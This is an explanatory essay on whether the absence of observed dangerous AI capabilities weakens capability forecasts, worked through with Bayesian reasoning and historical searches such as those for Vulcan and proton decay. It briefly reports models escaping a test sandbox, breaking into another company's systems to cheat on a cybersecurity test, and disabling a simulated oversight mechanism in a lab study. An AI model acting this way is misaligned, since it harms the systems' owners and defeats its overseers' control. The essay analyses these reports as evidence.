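# Whether the absence of observed dangerous capabilities counts against capability forecasts

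## What does it mean that a predicted capability has not been observed?

A capability forecast is a claim that an artificial intelligence (AI) system will be able to do a stated thing by some date, or at some level of training resources or general ability. The most disputed forecasts concern dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws at scale. Critics often reply that no AI system has yet shown the predicted ability. Governments have a practical stake in how much this weakens the forecast. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave a society exposed.

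*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has superhuman AI arriving by about 2027, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that any such system would kill humanity. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) makes the typical objection that what both predictions depend on has not been observed. In his reading, they require sustained recursive self-improvement (AI systems repeatedly redesigning themselves into better ones), autonomous strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment (a system pursues aims its makers did not intend and nobody can correct it). He found no instance of any of these from 2023 to 2025. He also anticipates the common reply that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. He answers that the mathematician I. J. Good first described an "intelligence explosion" sixty years ago, and that so long a period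 without evidence of one "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism".

A claim that a capability has not been observed holds only as of the date it was made. El Louadi finished his article on 30 November 2025 and described the models of that time as narrow artefacts. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get information that helped them cheat on the test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recounts the episode. The break-in falls well short of recursive self-improvement or lethal misalignment, but it fits poorly with El Louadi's description of the models as narrow.

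### Four situations behind one phrase

"Not observed" can describe several situations. A non-observation means that nobody has seen the predicted capability, whether or not anyone looked for it. A null result is a non-observation in which someone searched or tested for the capability and did not find it.

A predicted capability may not have been observed because the system the forecast is about does not exist yet. In June 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a press event in Paris that people worried about AI because they could not imagine how a technology that did not yet exist could be safe. He compared this to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe (Fortune, 2023). LeCun meant to calm his audience, but his comparison also applies to observation, since in 1930 there was no turbojet that anyone could have seen fail or work.

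A predicted capability may also be unobserved because nobody has tested an existing system for it. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, a claim about what a system can do needs to specify the system's version and the test conditions, including its settings, its tools and how much computation it may use. Testing a chatbot without tools therefore doesn't show what the same model can do with a command line. Some systems are also unavailable to outside testers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, autonomous agent work and generating data, and which it had no plans to release. Anthropic can evaluate Model 2, but people without access cannot, so their not having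 seen it do something reflects their lack of access. Even wide access may not reveal a capability immediately. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that unexpected capabilities often come to light only after developers have built and deployed a system.

In other cases, testers did look for a capability and did not find it. CSIS cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which leading models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage biological task. This null result applies to those models and those participants. A test can also leave the question open. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. A critic could have said in both cases that nobody had demonstrated the dangerous capability.

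Finally, someone may have found the ability and kept all or most of the finding private. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, in April 2026, it disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had spent the preceding weeks identifying thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. During those weeks, an outsider could have written in good faith that no AI system had shown such an ability. Even after the announcement, Anthropic withheld the details of the more than 99% of flaws that had no patch yet, to keep attackers from using them. This gap between insiders and outsiders is not limited to one model. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, relaying a report by Axios, describes unreleased systems at OpenAI and Anthropic as far more capable than the public ones. One of them, a research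 version of Claude, helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

One observer may not have tested a model that another already knows is dangerous, so a report that a capability has not been observed depends partly on what the observer was in a position to know.

### The forecast and the theory behind it

A forecast specifies an ability and a time. The forecaster usually derives it from a theory of why abilities appear and how quickly, often called a forecasting model. An observation, or the lack of one, can be evidence against the forecast but not the theory, or against the theory but not the forecast.

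Forecasts by AI Futures, a group to which Kokotajlo belongs, show how loosely a predicted date can depend on the theory behind it. The group forecasts when a company building general AI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. In AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), three months after the group published its forecasting model, Kokotajlo moved his median date (the date he considers as likely to be too late as too early) from late 2029 to mid 2028. If mid 2028 passes without an Automated Coder, that median will have been too early, but the theory could still be sound if the error was in the assumed rate of progress.

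El Louadi mostly argues against the theory of an intelligence explosion. Good reasoned that a machine able to design better machines would set off a feedback loop. El Louadi infers that each further gain should then take less human effort and computing power, and he cites figures that show the reverse. Yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025. Over much of the same period, the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. The exam scores are weak support, because an exam has a maximum mark and gains shrink as systems approach it, whatever drives progress. Even if he is right and no feedback loop was under way by 2025, that would not count against a forecast of a dangerous hacking ability based simply on companies buying more computing power. El Louadi himself credits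 progress to this kind of human-controlled spending. His evidence bears only on forecasts that need an intelligence explosion, even when other forecasts predict the same ability for the same year.

### Ability and inclination

Some forecasts are about what a system will be able to do, and others are about what it will do, which also requires an inclination to do it. Researchers call such inclinations propensities. El Louadi's list includes both abilities and propensities. Recursive self-improvement is an ability, while misalignment concerns what a system tends to aim at. LeCun made this distinction in 2023. According to Fortune, he thought there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, but he rejected the idea that they would want to take over, which he called a projection of human nature.

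Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference in mathematical form. For an ability they use a standard formula from the theory of educational testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty the chance of success is one half, and more ability always raises it. An inclination works differently, since a system can have too much of it as well as too little. So the formula for an inclination multiplies two such curves:

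P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the inclination, l and u are the lower and upper ends of the band in which the system does well, and A scales the peak to 1. One of their examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500, which have average payoffs of $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious system takes the certain $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500. Both miss the best option, the 50% chance of $30, although the arithmetic is trivial.

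Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted performance better from ability and inclination together than from either alone, across six families of language models. They measured mild traits, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, so the experiments do not show how dangerous inclinations behave. The results do support the general caution that a system can fail at a task because it lacks the inclination, even if it has the skill. The researchers give the example of a system with excellent communication skills and little tendency to manipulate, which may well fail at persuading people. Someone who sees only the failure cannot tell whether the system lacks the skill or the inclination.

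Bengio and colleagues argue that to escape human control, an AI system would need sufficient abilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and the opportunity to do so, meaning a setting that gives it the necessary access. If nobody has seen such an escape, any of these could be missing. Experimenters can sometimes separate ability from propensity by supplying the inclination themselves. In one laboratory study that the report describes, researchers gave models a goal and told them to reach it "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism. The result shows that those models were able to do this, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would have done without the instruction. In ordinary use, a dangerous ability may go unobserved because neither the user nor the system had any reason to exercise it. CSIS adds that a model can be dangerous without having harmful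 aims, since an obedient model can help a malicious user.

### Degrees of belief and Bayes' rule

El Louadi's phrase "Bayesian update" refers to a rule for changing one's mind. The rule treats a probability as a degree of belief, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. The belief someone holds before a new observation is the prior, and the belief afterwards is the posterior. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For example, a probability of 25% corresponds to odds of 1 to 3.

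The remaining ingredient is the likelihood ratio: how probable the observation is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. Bayes' rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 25% chance that her neighbour has come home early from a holiday. In the evening she sees a light in his window. If he is home, the chance of a light is 0.9. If he is away, it is 0.1, because a relative sometimes comes in to water the plants. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9. Prior odds of 1 to 3 become posterior odds of 9 to 3, and her probability rises from 25% to 75%. If the neighbour had put his lamp on a timer, a light would have been equally likely whether or not he was home, so the ratio would have been 1 and her probability would have stayed at 25%.

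Two quantities carry this over to capability forecasts. The detection probability, d, is the chance that someone would have observed the predicted thing by now if the hypothesis were true. The false-sign probability, f, is the chance that someone would have made the same observation even if the hypothesis were false. In the example d is 0.9 and f is 0.1. A non-observation then has probability 1 − d if the hypothesis is true and 1 − f if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is:

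(1 − d) / (1 − f)

The values of d and f can differ considerably between a dated forecast and the theory behind it, so it has to be clear from the start which hypothesis they belong to. Both also depend on who is looking. For a member of the public, d includes the chance that a company which finds a capability will announce it. For the company's own testers, d depends on the tests they run and on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and effort they use to get the model's best performance.

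The false-sign probability, f, is easy to forget, but observers can see apparent signs of an ability that is missing. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Someone could take that as a sign that AI enables novices to produce viruses, although writing a protocol is different from carrying it out. The hypothesis may also be false in several ways. AI progress might stall for good, or the ability might arrive five years after the forecast date, and false signs may be more common in one case than in the other. A single value of f averages over these cases, weighted by their probabilities. El Louadi asks for an update without estimating d or f, which leaves the size of the update open.

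Not observing a predicted capability counts against the forecast if non-observation is less likely when the forecast is true than when it is false. El Louadi holds that this is the case for the intelligence explosion. If non-observation is equally likely either way, it is neutral, which is what people often mean when they say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. If it is more likely when the forecast is true, it counts in the forecast's favour. That sounds perverse for most forecasts, but some forecasters expect that a sufficiently capable system would hide what it can do.

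## Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is a common reply to the argument that something does not exist because nobody has found it. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the slogan to a Victorian dispute about erratics, boulders that differ from the rock around them. In 1894 Henry Howorth argued that Danish pirates had brought some of England's erratics over as ship anchors. If a great glacier had carried them, he asked, where was its moraine, the bank of debris that builds up at a glacier's front edge? Thomas Sheppard replied in 1895 that geologists might already have found one. He added that the lack of a moraine would not mean there had been no ice sheet, and he quoted the slogan, which he credited to the geologist Dugald Bell.

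Two years later Bell himself argued from absence. According to one theory of the time, drifting ice had dropped the boulders while the sea covered the land. Bell answered that such a sea would have left traces in a great many places, and that the few traces other geologists cited probably had some other cause. This is consistent with his slogan if a glacier could easily leave no visible moraine, but a sea over the whole country would almost certainly leave traces. The detection probability d would then be low for the moraine and high for the sea.

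### Why a missing observation must lower belief

Let H be a hypothesis and E an observation that would support it, such as a model passing a test. H can be true together with E or true without E, so its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those two cases. The probability of having both H and E is the probability of E multiplied by the probability of H once E has occurred, which mathematicians write as P(H | E). The case without E works the same way. This gives:

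P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

The prior probability of H is an average of the two beliefs a person might hold after learning whether E occurred, each weighted by how likely she is to end up with it. An average lies between the numbers that go into it. So if seeing E would raise her belief in H, failing to see E must lower it, unless E was certain to happen or certain not to.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, named the rule that nobody can expect, on average, to become more confident by looking at evidence. The possible gains and losses in confidence may differ in size, but they balance once each is weighted by its probability. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that a model has some ability, and thinks a test has a 98% chance of revealing the ability if it is there and no chance otherwise. A pass would raise her confidence by only 5 points, while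 a failure, which she considers about 7% likely, would lower it to about 28%.

Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with the work of Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a prisoner's fear as proof of guilt, but they also took calm as proof, since they believed witches put on a bold front. Under the rule, fear and calm cannot both raise the probability of guilt. Similarly, someone who would treat a demonstration of a dangerous capability as confirming a forecast has to treat the lack of one as counting against it, at least slightly.

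### How much a non-observation weighs

With d as the detection probability and f as the false-sign probability, Bayes' rule gives one multiplier for each outcome:

- after a find: posterior odds = prior odds × d / f
- after no find: posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

If 50 of 100 hypotheses are true, each has a prior of 50%. Suppose f is 0, so false hypotheses never produce the sign. If d is 0.9, 45 of the true hypotheses produce it. Of the 55 hypotheses that don't, 5 are true, or about 9%. If d is 0.02, only one true hypothesis produces the sign, and 49 of the other 99 are true, or about 49.5%. If d is 0, the absence of the sign leaves the probability at 50%.

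The table repeats these results and adds cases in which false signs occur. The prior is 50% throughout.

| d | f | Chance of seeing nothing | Belief in H after seeing nothing | Belief in H after a find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 55% | 9% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 0 | 99% | 49.5% | 100% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 50% | no find possible |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 30% | 17% | 64% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 50% | 90% | 10% |

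Absence is neutral whenever d equals f, whether or not both are zero. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, imagines looking for bear tracks in the snow around his cabin. Normally, a lack of tracks is evidence that no bear has visited. But if a friend who always covers up bear tracks is staying with him, he will see none whether or not a bear came, so their absence isn't evidence either way. The same is true for someone who stays indoors and never looks. Similarly, in an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, a net with wide holes catches no small fish whether or not the lake contains any.

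Absence of evidence supports a hypothesis when d, the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, is smaller than f, the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", a dog does not bark during the night, and Holmes concludes that the dog knew the culprit. Suppose the dog barks at 10% of familiar visitors and 90% of strangers. Then d is 0.1 and f is 0.9, and silence raises the probability that the visitor was familiar from 50% to 90%.

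People sometimes treat a lack of evidence for a hypothesis as support for it when it isn't. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He thought a fifth column, a hidden group working for the enemy, was timing its attack. Yudkowsky replies in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007) that a fifth column might wait, but sabotage is even less likely if there is no fifth column. The lack of sabotage therefore counted slightly against Warren's hypothesis. It could have supported his hypothesis only if an act of sabotage would have been evidence against a fifth column.

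### Missing fossils

Sober accepts the mathematics but still thinks the slogan is partly right. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, presents Sober's example as an expedition to find a fossil intermediate in form between two species. The species either share an ancestor or have separate origins. Creationists cite the absence of such fossils as evidence against common ancestry.

Invented numbers illustrate Sober's point. Suppose that an intermediate certainly existed if the species share an ancestor, and that there is a 10% chance that one existed if they do not. Suppose also that any intermediate had a 1% chance of leaving a fossil that this expedition would find. Then the probability of a find is 0.01 with common ancestry (d) and 0.001 without it (f). A find multiplies the odds of common ancestry by 10, which raises a 50% belief to 91%. An empty dig multiplies them by 0.99/0.999,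 which lowers a 50% belief to 49.8%. A find changes the belief far more than an empty dig does because a find was unlikely either way, and especially unlikely if the species had separate origins.

All this assumes that the expedition dug where it planned to and found nothing. If its truck broke down on the way, or it has not yet reported, the lack of a reported find is not evidence about ancestry.

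Sober therefore holds, as Brewer reports, that the slogan is strictly false but close to true wherever a find was unlikely. The small effect of a null result can be ignored for a single dig, but it accumulates over many searches because each null result multiplies the odds again. With d at 0.02 and f at 0, a hundred null results lower a hypothesis's probability from 50% to about 12%, provided that the searches are independent. If they all fail for the same reason, such as digging in the wrong kind of rock, the later ones add little. Yudkowsky similarly argues that gaps in the fossil record matter little when palaeontologists already have many strong finds, but that if there were no finds at all it would be "time to worry".

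Absence of evidence can also be real evidence and still support a false conclusion. Palaeontologists believed the coelacanth, a fish, had died out in the Cretaceous period because they had found no later fossils. In 1938 someone caught a living one off South Africa. Either the palaeontologists had overestimated the chance that surviving coelacanths would leave fossils for them to find, or they had been unlucky.

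### Who decides what d is?

Strevens doubts that statisticians mean only that absence is weak evidence, as Sober suggests, because it would be odd for them to print a slogan they knew to be false on T-shirts. He proposes that they mean absence is not objective evidence, where evidence is objective, roughly, if scientists agree on how strongly it counts. Everyone agrees that a creature that never existed leaves no fossils. But d, the chance of finding a fossil of a creature that did exist, depends on where it lived, what ate it, how its remains might have fossilized and where the expedition dug. Experts disagree about all of these, so they disagree about d and about how strongly finding no fossils counts against the creature's existence.

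A find avoids this problem because the disputed probability cancels out. In the fossil example, let q be the chance that an intermediate, if it existed, would leave a fossil that the expedition finds. Then d is q and f is 0.1q. A find multiplies the odds by q/0.1q, which is 10 for any value of q. An empty dig multiplies them by (1 − q)/(1 − 0.1q), which is 0.99 if q is 1% and 0.11 if q is 90%. Two palaeontologists who hold those two views of q would therefore agree on how much a find should change the odds, but their multipliers for an empty dig would differ by a factor of nine.

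Strevens points out that, on this reading, a failed search never becomes scientific evidence that a thing does not exist, however long it lasts, unless people have looked everywhere. He is interpreting the slogan rather than defending it, and he allows that the doctrine may go "a little too far". It does go too far, because scientists can agree that evidence is strong without agreeing on an exact figure. If f is 0 and nobody can defend a value of d below 0.7, everyone must accept that the odds fall by at least 70%. Strevens's worry is serious where reasonable estimates of d go down almost to zero, as they do for fossils.

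Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard, and two years of searching failed to find the wreck. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they used those failures to work out where to look next. They represented the wreck's possible positions by 75,000 points, initially of equal weight. For each failed search, they multiplied the weight of each point by 1 − d, where d was the chance that the search would have found the wreck if it had been at that point. Then they rescaled the weights to add up to one again.

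Much of this rested on judgement. In the summer of 2009 two ships spent 31 days listening for the acoustic beacons on the aircraft's two flight recorders. From earlier crashes, the team estimated that each beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving the impact. They gave the sensors a 0.9 chance of detecting a working beacon within 1,730 metres. This made d 0.92 if the beacons survived or failed independently, and 0.72 if they survived or failed together. The team chose a weighted average of 0.77, so they multiplied the weight of every point near the ships' tracks by 0.23. They distrusted their calculation of d for the first six days of searching by air and ship. They thought a working search was so unlikely to have missed all the debris that they put a 70% chance on the search having been ineffective for some unknown reason.

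Searchers guided by the team's maps found the wreck in April 2011, within a week, in an area that the listening ships had covered thoroughly. A recovered beacon gave no signal when investigators connected it to a fully charged battery, so the listening search probably never could have succeeded. The right multiplier would then have been 1, not 0.23. Stone and colleagues had already doubted the beacons and had drawn a second map that assumed neither worked. On that map, the wreck lay in an area of high probability.

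One successful search cannot show that estimates of d based partly on judgement are usually good. It does show that they can be worth acting on, which is more than Strevens's reading of the slogan allows. But the mistake about the beacons supports part of his worry, because whether the silence was strong evidence or none depended on one doubtful assumption about the equipment. Stone and colleagues concluded that they should have estimated the position of the wreck and the failure of the beacons together. Each other area that turned out to be empty would then also have raised the probability that the beacons had failed.

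### Absence where nobody expected a find

Brewer raises a different objection to the probabilistic account. He argues that scientists rightly treat absence as evidence even where they had little reason to expect a find. His example is plate tectonics, the movement of the plates that make up the Earth's outer shell. Estimates of when it began range from about 4 billion years ago to within the last billion. Three kinds of rock, including blueschist, may form only when plates move. Apart from a few older specimens of one kind, geologists find them only in rock from roughly the last billion years. The geologist Robert Stern has taken their absence from older rock as evidence that the plates were not then moving as they do now.

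Traces from so long ago rarely survive, so Brewer thinks that on the probabilistic account their absence should provide almost no evidence. He instead defends Stern's practice on pragmatic grounds, because treating the absence as real gives geologists a reason to examine their auxiliary assumptions, the further assumptions a theory needs before it predicts anything observable.

As Brewer acknowledges, Stern's own reasoning fits the probabilistic account, because Stern argues that the traces would have survived. The abundances of the three kinds of rock rise and fall together over time. This would not happen if erosion had destroyed most of the rock, because erosion should affect each kind differently. Stern also notes that other signs of plate movement survive from about 1.8 to 2 billion years ago and from the last billion years, and infers that they would have survived from the period in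 between. Brewer points out that some other process might have destroyed all three kinds of rock equally, or that a catastrophe might have wiped out the traces of one particular period. Both objections concern the value of d, and Stern's conclusion depends on how well he can show that d is high.

Brewer's pragmatic argument gives a good reason to investigate a hypothesis, but not to believe it. A geologist may sensibly spend a year testing an idea she thinks has a 5% chance of being right. Brewer answers that Bayesians define a degree of belief as a willingness to act as if something were true. But the geologist is acting as if the idea were worth testing, and she would not bet on it at even odds.

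His example is more useful for showing how scientists come to know d. Geologists have suggested that old blueschist eroded away, that a hotter Earth recycled its crust faster and destroyed it, or that early plate movements did not produce it. If any of these explanations is right, d is low. As geologists rule them out, d rises and the missing rock becomes stronger evidence.

### Forecasts that no record can refute

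Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, pointed out that no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, while a single black one refutes it. Claims that something exists need only one example to prove them, but no number of white swans can refute the claim that black swans exist, since the next one might be black.

A single demonstration would prove the claim "some AI will some day do X", but no finite record can refute it, because there is always a later day. Popper made a similar point about the statement that all men are mortal, which nobody can refute because a man of any age might still die next year. One living man of 150 would, however, refute the statement that all men die before the age of 150. A deadline makes the claim about AI refutable in the same way, since "some AI will do X by the end of 2030" is false if 2031 begins and no AI has done X. In practice, someone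 also has to establish that no AI has done it, which is difficult if companies keep their strongest systems private.

A claim can lose support without being refuted. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that an AI will do X by the end of 2030, a 40% chance that one will do it later, and a 20% chance that none ever will. She is then 80% confident that it will happen some day. If 2030 ends and X has clearly not happened, the claim that it would happen by then is refuted. That leaves 40% for later and 20% for never, so her confidence that it will happen some day falls to 40 out of 60, or 67%. The formula gives the same result, with d at one half and f at zero. The fall follows from her own probabilities, and she would have avoided it only if she had given X no chance of happening by the end of 2030. Popper would still have objected to this reasoning, since he rejected induction altogether.

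### The argument from ignorance

In an argument from ignorance, someone concludes that a claim is false because nobody has proved it true, or true because nobody has proved it false. People on both sides of the debate about AI can make this mistake, either by saying that AI cannot do something because nobody has shown that it can, or by saying that AI will do it because nobody has shown that it can't.

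An argument from absence of evidence is sound when a person has no evidence for a claim, knows that she would have some if it were true, and concludes that it is false. The argument is fallacious if she would have no evidence even if the claim were true. Stephens takes this distinction from Douglas Walton, a philosopher who studied such arguments. For example, a traveller who finds no 3.15 train in a complete timetable may conclude that there isn't one, but the same conclusion would be a guess if the timetable were incomplete. The traveller relies on what logicians call the closed-world assumption, which *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* defines as the assumption that a proof would have turned up if one were available.

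Walton's sound version corresponds to a d of 1 and his fallacious version to a d of 0. Most real cases fall in between, where absence makes a claim less probable without proving it false. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, used the slogan at a press conference in Brussels in June 2002. Stephens tests it on the United Nations inspectors' search for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The inspectors had looked, he argues, and signs such as suspicious buildings were more likely if the weapons existed than if they did not. Their failure to find such signs was therefore evidence that the weapons did not exist, though his proof does not show how strong that evidence was, and other evidence might have outweighed it. By contrast, he says, if nobody has looked for a drug's harmful side effects, the lack of reported harm is no evidence that the drug is safe.

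El Louadi's argument that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical also needs a premise about d. He has to show that if I. J. Good was right, an explosion would probably have begun by 2025 and people would have noticed it. Good predicted what would follow once a machine could design better machines, so the decades in which nobody had built such a machine are weak evidence against his prediction.

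## What happened to scientific theories whose predicted objects were not found?

Astronomers and physicists have often predicted objects that nobody had yet seen, and many of the searches ended long ago. At first, a critic could have objected to each prediction that nobody had found the object. Some of the objects were later found and others never were. The strength of the critic's objection depended mainly on the detection probability d.

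### Neptune, Vulcan and the neutrino

In the early 1840s Uranus was straying from the path predicted by Newton's law of gravity. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and calculated where that planet should be. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle searched there with the Berlin Observatory's telescope and found Neptune that night, within one degree of the predicted position. Galle had a new star chart of that part of the sky, so he could identify a planet as a dot that was not on the chart. His search was very likely to find the planet if it existed, so finding nothing would have been strong evidence against it. James Challis had been searching from Cambridge since July without such a chart. He recorded Neptune twice in August but failed to recognise it, so his weeks without a discovery were only weak evidence that no planet was there.

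Le Verrier also applied the method to Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves forward along its orbit by 43 arcseconds per century more than the pull of the known planets can explain (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In 1859 he proposed that one or more small planets circled the Sun inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers named the planet Vulcan. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019) explains that the 43 arcseconds constrained Vulcan's mass and distance from the Sun, so astronomers knew roughly what kind of body to look for.

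Vulcan was much harder to look for than Neptune, because it would always have been near the Sun in the sky. The best chances came during a total solar eclipse, or when the planet crossed the Sun as a dark spot. According to *A Search for Vulcanoids with the STEREO Heliospheric Imager* (2013), the first searchers relied on their eyes, and nobody used photographic plates until the 1901 eclipse over Sumatra. Plates from the 1922 eclipse set the tightest limit of the early searches, at magnitude 8.5, which is roughly ten times fainter than the faintest star visible to the naked eye. Later searches would therefore have been more likely to detect a Vulcan of any given size.

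*The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014) mentions numerous supposed sightings of Vulcan in the late 19th century, and *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) cites an 1879 list of real or supposed crossings of the Sun by such bodies since 1761. None was confirmed. People who watch the Sun for a dark dot sometimes report one whether or not the planet exists, so the false-sign probability f was high and a single report was weak evidence.

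Eclipse expeditions in 1901, 1905 and 1908 looked for Vulcan among other things and found nothing credible, but Vulcan kept some support while nobody had a better explanation of Mercury's motion. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity accounts for the 43 arcseconds without an extra planet. The failed searches had already made Vulcan less likely, and his explanation removed the reason for believing in it. A few critics of relativity continued to promote Vulcan.

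The neutrino, by contrast, went undetected for 26 years without losing much credibility. Wolfgang Pauli proposed it in 1930 to explain why energy seemed to vanish when certain atomic nuclei decayed. In 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a neutrino could pass through about 10¹⁶ kilometres of solid matter, or roughly a thousand light years, before hitting anything. With the equipment of the time, the chance of detecting one, d, was practically zero, so the lack of a detection wasn't evidence either way. That changed once physicists had nuclear reactors, which give off neutrinos in enormous numbers. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines set up a detector beside a reactor in South Carolina, and in 1956 they reported about three captures an hour. They knew roughly how many to expect, so recording none in a few months would have counted against the neutrino far more than the previous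 quarter of a century without a detection.

### Blaming the theory or its auxiliary assumptions

To predict the position of Uranus, an astronomer needs Newton's law and auxiliary assumptions, including a list of the bodies that pull on the planet. If Uranus is not where the astronomer predicted, either the law or one of the auxiliary assumptions is false, and the observation alone does not show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued in 1906 that an experiment can never test a physical hypothesis in isolation. For both Uranus and Mercury, Le Verrier kept the law and added a body to the list. He was right about Uranus, but explaining Mercury's orbit required replacing the law.

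Bayes' rule shows how much a failed prediction should lower confidence in a theory and how much in an auxiliary assumption. Suppose a physicist is 90% sure of a theory and 60% sure of an auxiliary assumption, and considers the two independent. An experiment will find a new particle if both are true and nothing otherwise. Out of 100 equally likely cases, both are true in 54, only the theory in 36, only the auxiliary assumption in 6, and neither in 4.

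The experiment finds nothing, which rules out the first 54 cases. The theory is true in 36 of the remaining 46, so her confidence in it falls from 90% to 78%. The auxiliary assumption is true in only 6 of the 46, so her confidence in it falls from 60% to 13%. A colleague who started out 60% sure of the theory and 90% sure of the auxiliary assumption would end up 13% sure of the theory and 78% sure of the assumption.

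When a search fails, people mostly blame whatever they trusted less beforehand. This is reasonable, and it explains how two competent people can draw opposite lessons from the same failed search. It becomes evasion when someone replaces each failed assumption with a new one that nobody can check. Le Verrier's proposals of unseen planets were a respectable way to repair a theory because other astronomers could look for the planets.

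### Protons that did not decay

In the 1970s physicists developed grand unified theories, in which the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces are a single force at very high energies. The simplest of these theories uses a mathematical symmetry called SU(5). In such theories protons, which seem to last forever, eventually decay. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (Dawid and Wells, 2024) reports that theorists expected the proton to live for about 10³⁰ years, and that experimenters built detectors sensitive enough to test this. In the summer of 1983 the Irvine-Michigan-Brookhaven experiment announced that it had found no decays, which meant a lifetime of at least 1.9 × 10³¹ years. According to the paper, interest in unification then waned because physicists had been so confident that the experiment would find decays.

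That confidence depended on an auxiliary assumption about the energy at which the forces unite. The proton's predicted lifetime grows with the fourth power of this energy, so a modest error in the energy causes a huge one in the lifetime. In the early 1990s theorists combined better measurements with supersymmetry, a further theory about particles, and raised their estimate of the energy from at most 10¹⁴ to about 2 × 10¹⁶ gigaelectronvolts (GeV, a unit of energy and mass; a proton's mass is about 1 GeV). This increase of at least 200-fold by itself lengthened the predicted lifetime more than a billionfold. The null results ruled out the simplest SU(5) theory, but the wider family of unified theories survived.

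Super-Kamiokande, a huge underground tank of water in Japan, has continued the search. Each of its limits applies to one way a proton might decay. *Search for proton decay via p→e+η and p→μ+η* (2024) reports a lifetime of at least 1.4 × 10³⁴ years for decay into a positron and a particle called an eta meson. *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (2026) reports at least 1.72 × 10³³ years for decay into a positron and an invisible massless particle. The 2026 analysis used all the data from the years when the tank held pure water, equivalent to watching 401,000 tonnes of water for a year.

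The value of d depends heavily on the proton lifetime that each version of the theory predicts. That much water contains roughly 1.3 × 10³⁵ protons. If protons lived for 10³⁰ years on average, about 130,000 of them would have decayed during the search. The experimenters could hardly have missed them all, so finding none rules out that version. If protons lived for 10³⁶ years, the expected number of decays would be 0.13, and the chance of even one would be about one in eight, so finding none barely counts against that version.

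For the theories as a whole, Dawid and Wells estimate a 0.8 chance that nobody would have seen a proton decay if the forces do not unite, a 0.1 chance if they unite without supersymmetry at reachable energies, and a 0.5 chance if they unite with it. On these estimates, the null results cut the odds of unification without such supersymmetry, compared with no unification, to an eighth of their earlier value, and the odds of unification with it to five eighths.

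### Supersymmetry before the Large Hadron Collider

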